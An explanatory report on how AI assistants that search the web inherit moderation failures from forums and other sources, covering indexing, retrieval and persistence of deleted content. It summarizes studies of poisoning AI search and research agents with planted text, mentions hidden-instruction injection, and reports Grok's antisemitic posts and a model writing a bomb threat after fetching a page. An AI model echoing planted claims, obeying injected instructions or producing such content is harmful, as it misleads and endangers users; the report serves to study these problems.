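# How AI assistants that search the web inherit the moderation failures of the platforms they draw on

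## How web content reaches an AI answer

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Many assistants can search the web before they answer. Some also act on what they find, by opening links, buying things or installing software, and these are usually called agents.

Many people now use assistants where they once used a search engine. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, cites a figure of about 15 million American adults who called generative AI their main online search tool in 2024. In the European Union, ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly active users over the six months to September 2025, according to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026).

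The web pages behind those answers are mostly hosted by other organizations, such as forums, encyclopedias and software marketplaces. Moderation is the work people do there to decide what to remove, restrict or label. An upstream platform is a service that hosts content an assistant later uses, and the content supply chain is the route from author to platform to search index to assistant to user. If moderators miss something harmful, the assistant may repeat it. The assistant may also repeat harmful content that moderators caught, if their verdict gets separated from the text along the supply chain.

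### What a model learned and what it looks up

A language model writes the assistant's text, and it gets its information in two ways. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes these as separate pipelines.

One way web content reaches an answer is through training. Before release, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The more often an idea occurs in that text, the more likely it is to appear in later answers, as Çetin and colleagues explain. The finished model consists of these parameters, not a collection of documents from which someone could remove one bad forum post. Lorente and Gardhouse note that its knowledge can no longer be attributed to specific sources.

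The other way web content reaches an AI answer is retrieval, in which the system fetches outside documents when it answers. Engineers developed the combination of a trained model and retrieval, called retrieval-augmented generation, partly because models made things up and lacked information about events after their training ended.

AI assistants do not search the web for every question. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent news, current prices, and facts that might have changed about particular organizations, people or products. It also searches when a user asks it to look something up. For established facts and basic science, it answers from training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46 percent of its queries.

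A platform that deletes a post today can, at least in principle, keep it out of tomorrow's searches, but the deletion doesn't change a model that was trained on the post last year. Search engines have had two decades to develop ways of blocking problem sites, and Çetin and colleagues find that nothing as efficient or definite seems to exist for what a model learned in training.

### From a forum post to the index

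Suppose a member of a home-repair community on Reddit, a large discussion site, falsely claims that a manufacturer has withdrawn the recall of a space heater and that the heater is safe to leave on overnight. The author alone decides to publish the post. Reddit stores it with the username, time, community, replies and other readers' votes. Upvotes also add to the author's "karma", a running score that *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* describes.

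Two groups can now moderate the post. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, a filing with California's attorney general, the company enforces a sitewide content policy, and the users who create and maintain each community write and enforce their own rules. Platforms in general can remove a post. They can also ban the author's account, which stops new posts but leaves open what happens to the old ones. If they keep the post up, they can set an age limit so that only people who state or prove that they are adults see it, demote it so that it is harder to come across, or label it with a warning. Ordinary readers also do a rough kind of moderation when they vote a post down.

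Reddit's "quarantine" is an example of demotion. It applies to a whole community, which then earns no revenue and disappears from the site's front page, though its posts stay online. *Reddit quarantined*, a study of the version Reddit introduced in September 2018, found mixed results. The quarantine reduced access to hateful material on Reddit but may have pushed some of it to places with less moderation. That might be an improvement for someone who reads only Reddit, but an assistant that searches the whole web could still find the material in those other places.

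Measures short of deletion are common even on small forums. In 2025, users of the software company Discourse's own forum flagged 2,216 items, and automated systems flagged 1,648 (Discourse, 2026). Moderators or their tools deleted 1,507 posts and hid nearly as many, 1,289. They also issued 35 warnings, suspended 19 accounts and deleted 1,526 accounts. This is a product forum, and the mix could be very different on a political or medical one.

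A platform can moderate a post by removing its text or by changing only what surrounds it, and the difference matters later, when a machine collects the post. A label, a very low score or a ban from the front page leaves the text intact and relies on the reader seeing the rest of the screen. Removal and these other measures are all moderation signals, meaning anything that shows what the platform decided, but only removal works on a machine that collects nothing except the text.

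The site's owner and the company that wants the content make the next decision. Usually the company sends a crawler, a program that visits and downloads pages, and the owner can turn crawlers away through a file named robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation for website owners lists one crawler that gathers pages for training and another that gathers them for search, and an owner can allow one and refuse the other. A third program visits a page when a user's question calls for it, and robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person initiated them.

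AI companies can also license a platform's content instead of crawling it. OpenAI's partnership with Reddit gives it access to Reddit's Data API, which lets OpenAI's software request data directly from Reddit's. OpenAI describes this content as "real-time, structured". According to Klonick and DiResta, Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google are reportedly worth $60 to $70 million each. The two routes may preserve different information. Structured data could include vote counts or removal notices in separate fields, if both companies wanted it to. A crawler gets the page as an anonymous visitor would, and may miss a warning label that the platform adds with a script after the page has loaded.

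Collected pages go into an index, a searchable copy of the web that a search system consults instead of the live web. Google's guide to its search engine divides the process into crawling, indexing (analyzing a page's content and storing it in Google's database) and serving. The company running the index decides what goes in, and Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any given page. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

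An index entry is a copy of a page from the crawler's last visit. If the crawler came on Monday and the moderators labelled the heater post on Tuesday, the copy has no label until the crawler returns. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for certain organizations in which ChatGPT searches only stored pages. It warns that those pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version, and that results may not show when OpenAI stored them.

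### From the index to the answer

When someone asks an assistant whether they can use the heater again, the assistant searches the web because the product's status may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT works with an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, and it may send more specific ones after looking at the first results. The user doesn't choose these queries, and a search for the heater's "recall status" could easily bring up different pages from a search for its "recall withdrawn".

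The search system then ranks the pages it has. A company that had no part in moderating the forum makes this second selection, and it may or may not consider how the forum's readers voted. OpenAI ranks by multiple factors intended to favour relevant and reliable information, but does not promise any site a place. Search engines can also favour particular sources, as some did with government and World Health Organization pages during the COVID-19 pandemic. An answer may depend on more than one company's ranking. When ChatGPT search launched, Fortune (2024) reported that it drew on Microsoft's Bing and other search engines that OpenAI did not name. Rankings also change without notice, sometimes enough to remove most of a large site's citations within days.

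The system takes extracts from the top results and passes them to the model. A search result in Anthropic's tool has four listed parts: the page's address, its title, the date of its last update, and the content in encrypted form. There is no field for a vote count, a warning label or any other moderation signal. If the moderators' note is part of the page's text and falls inside the extract, the model receives it as ordinary text. Otherwise the model gets the claim about the heater without the note. Developers who build products on the tool can restrict searches to a list of approved sites or exclude a list of bad ones, but these filters work on web addresses. They can exclude a forum or a section of one, but they can't limit results to posts that the moderators left alone.

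An assistant can also fetch the whole page, which makes the warning more likely to reach the answer. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves the full text of a page, though it does not support pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. A newer version lets the model write code that filters the text first and keeps only the relevant parts. This saves money and probably improves most answers, but it adds another point at which a line such as "moderators have marked this post as misleading" might get lost, because the line does not directly address a question about a heater.

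Whatever is left goes into the model's context window, the text that the model has available while it composes a reply. The window also contains the user's question, the developer's instructions and extracts from other pages. Most of the layout is gone by this stage. A heavily downvoted comment looks different from a popular one on Reddit, but both are plain sentences in the context window.

After retrieving documents, the model normally writes new text instead of pasting in what it found. Çetin and colleagues stress that it generates this text word by word, so it can garble a good source as well as repeat a bad one. Citations are supposed to let the reader check the answer. In Anthropic's tool, each citation includes the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, about a sentence or two. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises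 users to open the source, but there may be no source to open. Çetin and colleagues report that in most cases chatbots either give few or no clickable sources or cite less than half of the pages they visit.

### Takedown and delisting

When people say content was "taken off the internet," they often mean that it was either taken down or delisted. In a takedown, the host removes the content itself, so if Reddit deletes a post, anyone who follows a link to it finds nothing. In a delisting, whoever runs the search index removes a page from the results, sometimes because a court or regulator requires it, but the page stays online.

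After a page is taken down, copies can remain in any index that has not yet been updated. A delisting removes the page from one company's index but leaves the original online for anyone with the address, along with the entries in every other company's index. An assistant that draws on several search suppliers could therefore find a page through one supplier that another had dropped.

Site owners can largely delist their own sites from ChatGPT's search by blocking OpenAI's search crawler. A blocked site usually drops out of search answers within about a day, although it can still appear as a plain navigational link. The block does not cover OpenAI's training crawler, which has its own setting, and it may not stop ChatGPT from visiting a page at a user's request.

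### Reading links and reading an answer

A page of search results shows several titles and addresses and lets the reader choose among them. Someone who sees a forum thread next to a government recall notice can tell which is which before clicking on either. If they open the thread, they can also see its score, its label and the annoyed replies.

When an assistant composes an answer, it chooses among web pages for the reader, who gets one text, often with no indication of which pages the system passed over or how it settled conflicts between them. Çetin and colleagues add that chatbots tend to drop words like "might" and "may", so a guess in a forum can come out as a flat statement. The heater post would then reach the reader as a confident claim from the assistant itself.

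The order of the old list of links was always somebody's choice, and Çetin and colleagues cite experiments in which the ranking of results shifted undecided voters' preferences after a single search. A composed answer can also be better than a list. A model with both the recall notice and the forum post in its context may well discard the post, where a hurried person would have clicked on it.

But the list did send people to the page, where most moderation signals are. Lorente and Gardhouse cite 2025 research that found Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click through to another website as those who did not. A reader who never opens the thread won't see a warning label on the heater post.

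## What counts as an inherited moderation failure

When an assistant tells someone that the recalled space heater is safe, the forum's moderators may have missed a post that they should have removed. But the assistant may also have misread a sound page or made the claim up, and better moderation would have helped with neither. The term "inherited moderation failure" covers only bad answers and actions that effective moderation upstream would have prevented. In the usual case, four things are true:

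1. The content broke the platform's rules or the law.
2. The platform did not act, acted late, or took an action that did not travel downstream with the text.
3. The assistant relied on the content.
4. The answer would have been different if moderation had worked.

The heater post meets all four if the forum prohibits dangerous advice, the moderators are a day late in labeling the post, the assistant takes the claim from an older copy without the label, and the assistant would have found the recall notice when asked the same question if that copy had not been available.

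### Whose rules, and how late is late

The reference to rules and law follows the European Union's Digital Services Act. The forthcoming chapter *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, by Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, quotes the Act's definition of moderation as a service provider's efforts to detect, identify and address content that is illegal or breaks the provider's own terms. The measures listed include removing content, demoting it, disabling access to it and suspending accounts. Warning labels are not listed, but the list is open-ended, and this report counts them too.

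If only posts that broke the platform's rules or the law count, a platform with lax rules can hardly ever fail. When a forum has no rule against false medical advice, and the advice is legal, an assistant that repeats it has not inherited a moderation failure. The definition could instead cover posts that were false or harmful, but then someone would have to judge the truth of every post, and every joke that a machine might take seriously would count as a failure by its host. The narrower definition is probably still better because anyone can check a post against a published rule, although it could leave out a great many bad answers.

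The law also varies by jurisdiction. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). An answer based on an article from one of these outlets could be an inherited failure for a user in Paris but not for one in Texas.

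The term also covers cases where the platform did act, so it should not be read as assigning blame. If the moderators labelled the heater post promptly but the assistant received the text without the label, it seems unfair to fault the moderators, because everyone who visited the forum saw the warning. Their decision was lost when the text passed from one company to the other, and who should fix that is a separate question.

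"Late" needs similar care, because no large platform reviews everything at the moment of posting. For an assistant, a removal is late if a crawler collected the page before moderators acted, regardless of any legal deadline or the platform's usual speed. Even a diligent platform that removes a post after an hour is late if the crawler came after fifty minutes.

### Testing whether the content made a difference

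An assistant can retrieve a page without relying on it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and then write a long report. They recorded separately whether a planted text reached the agent, whether the report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned what the text promoted. With as few as 13 words added to a single page, the text reached agents in 57 to 76 percent of runs on a topic, while 38 to 51 percent of the reports cited the page. A report can also cite the page without mentioning the promoted item.

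So neither retrieval nor citation proves reliance. The model may even have learned the same claim in training and cited the page without using it. The best test is to remove the content and ask the same question again, which is why the definition depends mainly on whether the answer would have been different without that content.

That requirement has a well-known weakness when several platforms host the same claim. If three forums host the heater claim, each against its own rules, and one removes it, the assistant will still find it on the other two and give the same answer. Taken strictly, no single forum's failure made a difference, so none of them counts as having failed. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. A sensible fix is to ask what would have happened if the forums had enforced their rules on every copy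 that broke one.

Assistants also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so "would have been different" has to be a matter of probability. If an assistant repeats the heater claim in 40 of 100 runs when the post is available and in 5 of 100 when it is not, moderation would have prevented about 35 of the 40 bad answers. No one can tell which 35, but if the post never makes a bad answer less likely, the chance that it made the difference in any one of the 40 is 35/40.

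Zhang and colleagues could run something close to this test because they changed the agents' search results rather than the live web. On 460 high-risk questions about supplements, planted text on one page led the agents to recommend a fictional compound 10 percent of the time. The models could not have learned about the compound in training because it does not exist. In their experiments, no report mentioned a promoted item unless the agent had received the altered text. Real falsehoods seldom allow such a clean comparison because they tend to appear in several places at once.

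The new answer should also be better, not just different. When the same researchers removed all user-generated pages from what the agents retrieved, the planted text had no effect, but the reports got worse. An assistant that loses a hundred honest forum posts along with one dishonest one may not give better answers.

### Four forms

The plainest form is content that moderators never remove. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes a case that nearly meets all the conditions. The moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been covertly spamming it so that chatbots would pick up their posts. Rules against spam are meant to stop this kind of undisclosed advertising, and some of it evidently stayed up long enough for the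 moderators to see a pattern. The evidence that chatbots repeated these posts is weaker, because it rests on the moderators' account of what the companies were trying to do, but the 10 percent figure for the fictional compound makes it plausible that they did. Reddit has since started using its own AI against AI-written marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), which also notes that the site is one of the sources chatbots cite most.

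The second form is late removal. The r/Biohackers moderators responded by banning new posts about both subjects, but the ban alone doesn't remove old ones. Even where moderators do delete the old posts, copies may continue to affect answers for some time.

In the third form, the platform, publisher or government has made its decision, but the decision gets separated from the text. Examples include the EU's restrictions on Russian state media and scientific retractions. When a journal retracts an article, the text usually stays online with a notice attached as a warning label. Thelwall (2026, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82, 84 and 88 percent of cases. When they did spot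 a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

Thelwall also asked about 34,070 unretracted articles, and the models, given titles and abstracts, falsely claimed a retraction only 28 times. This is little evidence of good judgment, because a model that answers "not retracted" to nearly everything would score about as well. The models were working offline and might have done better if they had searched and found the notice. Training mostly failed to preserve the retraction label, and a model with search could lose it again if the notice falls outside the extract it receives.

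The fourth form, wrongful removal, leaves true material missing, so the conditions are reversed. The content broke no rule, the platform removed or blocked it anyway, the assistant therefore went without it, and the answer would have been better with it. The ban on r/Biohackers may turn out to be an example. It stops the companies, but also a patient who wants to describe the side effects of a prescribed hormone. An assistant asked about those side effects next year could have fewer first-hand accounts to draw on and proportionally more sales pages.

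Inherited failures are hardest to detect when they come from censored pages missing from the web, because there is no bad page to find. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study that found major models are likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders. Missing pages may explain some of these refusals, but a refusal can also come from a model's training, or from a separate layer on top of the model that blocks certain answers, which Stanusch and colleagues call active moderation. Of these causes, only missing pages make the answer an inherited failure.

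### Errors with other causes

An invented claim appears in no source, so no upstream moderator could have removed it. The false statements behind a Munich court ruling were of this kind. Checking for invention means looking for the claim in what the assistant retrieved. Companies have an interest in the result. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, its 2024 account of some widely mocked answers, that its AI search summaries generally do not make things up, and that mistakes usually come from misread queries, misread nuances or a shortage of good pages. This explanation places much of the blame on the web. Google also admitted that in a small number of cases its system had misread the language of a page, so the page was not the source of the error.

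A citation is wrong when the cited page doesn't contain the claim, even if the claim is true and the page is excellent. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, think invented claims and wrong citations are becoming less of a problem, but they expect bad sources to remain one even for a system that cites flawlessly. In their evaluation of an Icelandic information service about the EU, experts reviewed 187 answers based on web searches and flagged at least one source in 65 of them (35 percent), almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant.

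The rate of inherited moderation failure is presumably much lower than that 35 percent, and nobody can work it out from the flags alone. A partisan blog can be a poor source for a question about EU membership without breaking anyone's rules, and an irrelevant page may be accurate.

Poisoned training data is text that someone plants so that a model will learn from it. If the planted text broke a forum's rules, the forum's moderators also failed, but deleting the post will not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

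Instructions hidden in pages are a security problem for the assistant. They cause harm when the assistant follows them, whereas the heater post causes harm when the assistant accepts its claims as true. The two problems can overlap, since a forum may well prohibit hidden instructions. But a human moderator might never see invisible text, and an assistant that can't tell a command from a quotation would still be open to attack from any website, moderated or not.

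### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States, one overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the suggestion to a comment that the Reddit user Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. Google confirmed the general explanation, writing that some overviews had featured sarcastic or "troll-y" content from discussion forums.

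People often cite this case as the standard example of an assistant passing on a platform's rubbish, and the wording matches so nearly that the assistant's reliance on the comment is very clear. But the comment was a joke about pizza, and people reading the thread were in little danger of following it. The case doesn't count as an inherited moderation failure because the joke broke no rule, Reddit had no reason to remove it, and perfect moderation in 2013 would still have left it up in 2024.

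The summary lost context, but that does not make this case an inherited moderation failure. Readers could tell from the thread's tone that the comment was a joke, and the summary left that tone out. However, no moderator had made a decision about the comment that the summary could have left out. If ordinary irony counted as a moderation signal, so would everything else on a page, and the term would stop being useful.

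The advice to eat rocks, from the same weeks, is a little more complicated. It came from a satirical article, apparently in the Onion according to Fortune (2024), and Google explained that a geological software company had republished it on its own website. Readers on the Onion's site can tell from its name that an article is satire, but that cue was lost when the article appeared among pages about geology software, before any AI was involved. Hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so there was almost nothing else to find. Google called this a data void, meaning a question for which little reliable material exists.

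Google mostly changed its own system rather than the platforms it draws on. It limited satire and humour in AI Overviews, restricted user-generated content where it might mislead, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. It also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene and similar material, so it is not an error rate and would exclude much wrong advice.

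### Grok and the posts on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted a series of antisemitic remarks. It identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, made insinuations about her surname and recommended Adolf Hitler to deal with the problem. According to CBS News, users pointed out that the identification was wrong and that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok sometimes admitted the error, then resumed talking about Steinberg in the same conversation.

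xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back a set of outdated instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, the company said, Grok became "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. In a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, xAI stressed that the change was independent of the underlying language model.

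If this is right, Grok relied on posts that a stricter platform might have removed. Some of them probably did break X's rules, but xAI did not publish a list of the posts, so outsiders can't check which rules they broke or whether X's moderators had already reviewed them and left them up. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, which is hard to explain if it merely picked up the leanings of the people it was talking to. Musk, by contrast, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

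The timing suggests that Grok's instructions were the main cause. Extremist posts were already on X before the instructions changed on the night of July 7, and xAI's remedy was to remove those instructions. Moderation might well have reduced the damage by leaving Grok fewer extremist posts to echo, but Grok had not had a day like this on the same platform under its ordinary instructions. The case is best described as a failure of the assistant that a moderation failure may have made worse. Determining how much worse would require the posts in Grok's context when it wrote each reply, which xAI has.

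It is also an unusual case of inheritance because xAI had bought X that March in a $33 billion deal, as The New Arab reports, so no moderation signal could get lost passing between separate companies. Grok publishes on X, so its answers became X posts, which xAI then had to delete. Any other assistant that searched X that afternoon could have retrieved them.

### A hot-dog championship that never took place

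Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, gave his own account of the third case in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In early 2026 he published an article on his personal website claiming that competitive hot-dog eating is popular among technology journalists and that he had won a recent contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact.

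The claim had existed nowhere else, so there is no serious doubt about reliance on Germain's page or, at least on the first day, about the effect of removing it. But the case lacks a moderator. Germain owned the site, the article broke no rule there, and a silly boast about hot dogs is legal. The search company's failure to delist or demote the page would be a failure of ranking rather than moderation, because the company had never taken on the job of checking personal websites for truth.

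The subject also helped. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the search trend for the topic was a flat line, so there was no competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to claim the title with her own article, the assistant kept naming Germain. He suspects this was partly because his BBC article about the experiment repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. The correction got through at least once. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a Grok reply that calls Germain the reigning champion and then describes the article as deliberately fake.

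The title of that post shows how easily people confuse training with retrieval, the two ways a model gets information. Developers do not retrain and release a model within a day because of one new page on a little-visited website. The speed suggests that the model retrieved the page, so deleting it could also have an effect once the search indexes updated.

Germain chose hot dogs because he thought something stupid would draw attention to the problem, but he also found companies influencing answers about health products and retirement accounts. He cited a study in which about 44 percent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best of something drew on a blog post where a company ranked itself first. Like his hot-dog page, those posts are on websites their owners control, so better moderation on Reddit or Wikipedia will not affect them.

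### More harm after reading a warning

Unlike these cases, the experiment in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) often used pages that did not contain the bad material. The researchers took 320 harmful requests from an existing safety test and collected 1,405 real, unaltered web pages on the same subjects. They rated each page's stance from 1 (actively opposes the harmful behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). Eight open models from five families then received each request, either alone or with an instruction to fetch one of the pages and base the answer on it. Another model scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

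The average score rose 25 percent, from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a page that opposed the behaviour, such as a safety warning. It rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. One model refused outright to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting.

The researchers propose that a page on a dangerous subject activates related knowledge the model already has. Several of their checks support this. The harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. Pages on unrelated subjects produced an average score of 1.72, close to the score with no page.

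A moderator could not have done anything about the fire warden's page and would have had no reason to. Moderation could still have helped somewhat, because pages that enabled the behaviour raised the average to 2.91. If every enabling page the models fetched were replaced with a warning, the average would have been 0.66 points lower, but still 0.45 above where it started. This split is rough because pages with different stances also differ in length, authority and vocabulary, as Nawal and colleagues acknowledge, and because a language model did the scoring, although it agreed fairly well with human raters.

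The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused most of the requests, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in two versions of Gemini. All of these models are now old. The experiment also supplied the page's address, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant that does its own searching would reach such a page.

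Changing the agent did help. When the open models fetched the page in response to a harmless request and received the harmful request only afterwards, their average across pages of every stance fell from 2.66 to 2.44, with the pages unchanged.

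## Content removed at its source but still used in answers

Suppose the forum's moderators delete the space-heater post on a Wednesday instead of only labeling it. Someone who asks an assistant about the heater on Thursday may still read that the recall is off, because the assistant may be using another copy of the text. Persistence is the continued influence of content on answers after its removal at the source. How long it lasts depends on who holds the other copies and whether they learn of the deletion.

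### Where the other copies are

The most obvious copy of a removed post is in the search index. Crawlers typically revisit busy front pages often but old threads rarely. When a crawler does return, it has to detect the removal, and an error message in place of the page is a clear sign. If the forum leaves the thread up and replaces only the post with the word "removed", the search company has to reprocess the whole page and overwrite its stored copy. An assistant company that stores fetched pages itself has another copy to update.

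Other copies sit on websites that the forum does not control. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a marketing company $14 to promote an imaging technique that they had made up. Within 28 minutes, the company had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. The accounts weren't the researchers' own, so they could only ask the company and the platforms to delete the posts. If a moderator on one platform had spotted the hoax, the posts on the other four would have stayed up.

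An assistant can also save a conclusion instead of a page. An agent that helps run a household might write "heater: recall withdrawn" in its notes and consult them next winter without searching again. The note has no link to the forum post, so no crawler will correct it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, describes deletion requests that only partly propagate and deleted records that survive in data stores derived from them. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. The 435 works in the survey focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they discard it.

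Outsiders can't see how long such notes last in commercial products, but they can measure how long deleted content persists in search by publishing something, deleting it and continuing to ask about it.

### Deleting 27 articles

In the spring of 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai used ChatGPT to help write 27 articles, one on each of three topics for each of nine publishing platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese sites Zhihu and Sohu. Two of the topics were invented: a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks and an ergonomic keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers, which the researchers call markers, so that they could recognize their material in an answer even if it cited no sources.

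They then put the same questions to ten AI search platforms daily for 15 days. They deleted all 27 articles after the Day 11 measurements and kept asking through Day 15.

Over the first week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent contained a marker. These rates varied widely between platforms. The table gives each platform's first-week rates for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, with the week counted from the day the platform first cited an article.

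| AI search platform | Answers counted | Cited an article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | – | never | never |
| DeepSeek | – | never | never |

All of these rates were measured before the deletion. They matter here because a platform that had never used the articles had no material from them to drop afterward. Some platforms cited the articles without using much of their content. Perplexity, for example, cited the protocol in more than a third of its answers but never repeated a marker. Rates were much lower for the real debate, on which plenty of other material existed, with 19 percent of answers citing an article and 3.5 percent containing a marker.

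The deletion reduced citations but did not end them. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had cited the protocol from Day 1 and reached 34 citations a day by Day 10. It still cited the deleted articles on each of the four remaining days. Several other platforms also continued to cite them at a low level. Citations for the programming debate had stopped by Day 12.

Most citations of the keyboard articles came from Qwen before the deletion, and from Yuanbao and Doubao after it. Yuanbao had not cited the articles at all in the first week. It may have started in the days just before the deletion, or a stored copy may have begun to appear in its answers only after the original was gone. If so, a moderator who checks an assistant on the day of a removal and finds no citations can't conclude that the assistant won't use the content later.

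Liu and colleagues suggest cached pages, slow index updates and outdated retrieval systems as causes, but they did not test these against one another. Four days was too short to show when Doubao stopped using the deleted articles, so the experiment gives only a minimum duration for that platform. Because the researchers deleted every article at once, they had no undeleted group for comparison. Citation counts had fluctuated before Day 11, so some of the fall might have happened without the deletions.

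The results after the deletion are counts of citations, so they don't measure how often the answers still repeated the false details. But a citation to a deleted page is still a problem, because a reader who opens the source, as the companies advise, will find nothing there to check.

### How many answers a late removal affects

A rough model helps to show which delays matter most:

*exposed answers = queries per day × chance of retrieval × chance of endorsement × (days until removal + days of persistence − days until first indexed)*

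Endorsement here means that the assistant presents retrieved material as its own claim or recommendation. The bracket is the number of days the content is available to the assistant, from the day the index first picks up the page to the day the last usable copy disappears.

Take some invented figures. People ask about the heater 200 times a day, the assistant retrieves the false post 30 percent of the time, and it endorses the claim in half of those cases. That makes 30 exposed answers a day. If the index picks up the post after one day, the moderators remove it after ten, and copies persist for four more, the post is available for 13 days:

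200 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (10 + 4 − 1) = 390

Of these 390 answers, 120 come after the removal.

The 15 percent chance that an answer repeats the claim is invented, but it is at least plausible. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, once a platform had begun citing the articles, a marker appeared in 32 percent of answers for the made-up protocol and 3.5 percent for the real debate. A marker doesn't always mean the assistant endorsed the claim, since it could be quoting the claim to cast doubt on it.

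Faster moderation reduces the total number of answers that use the post, but a larger share of them come after its removal. If the moderators remove the post after two days instead of ten, the total falls from 390 to 150, and 120 of those 150 answers still come after the removal. A forum that already removes posts quickly can do little more by speeding up. The remaining harm depends on how soon other companies find out that the post was removed.

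The formula doesn't work if moderators remove a page before the index first picks it up. For removal after half a day, it would give 105 exposed answers, but the correct number is zero if no copy exists elsewhere. A forum that can remove posts that quickly benefits greatly, but most platforms don't seem to be set up to catch posts before they appear. Liu and colleagues tried to post harmless test material from new accounts on 22 platforms, and on 18 of them it appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. Indexing can be almost as fast. Doubao cited one of the marketing company's posts within an hour of the last one going up.

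The number of days until removal is the hardest value to fill in. Platforms usually count from a complaint, but the model's figure has to count from publication, which includes the time before anyone noticed the post. Liu and colleagues found a low risk of deletion on most platforms, but this is of little help in estimating the delay because their test posts gave moderators no reason to act.

The constant rates are also a simplification. If the chance of retrieval halves each day after removal, four days of persistence add about 28 exposed answers instead of 120. The decline in citations after Day 11 suggests that some fading is realistic. But a scandal that leads to a post's removal could also prompt more people to ask about it, and the days after removal would then produce the most exposed answers.

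### Deletion inside a vector index

In the model, removed content persists only until the last index drops the page. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost Echoes* that a deleted record can continue to shape results after that.

Many assistants use vector indexes to search by meaning instead of by exact words. Software turns each document into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that documents on similar subjects have similar vectors. It does the same with the user's question and returns the documents with the closest vectors. Comparing the question with every document would be slow, so a common design links each new document to some of its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the best matches. Deleting a document hides it from the results, but links the software created while it was there may remain. A later search could therefore take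 a different route, and perhaps return different documents, than if the deleted one had never existed.

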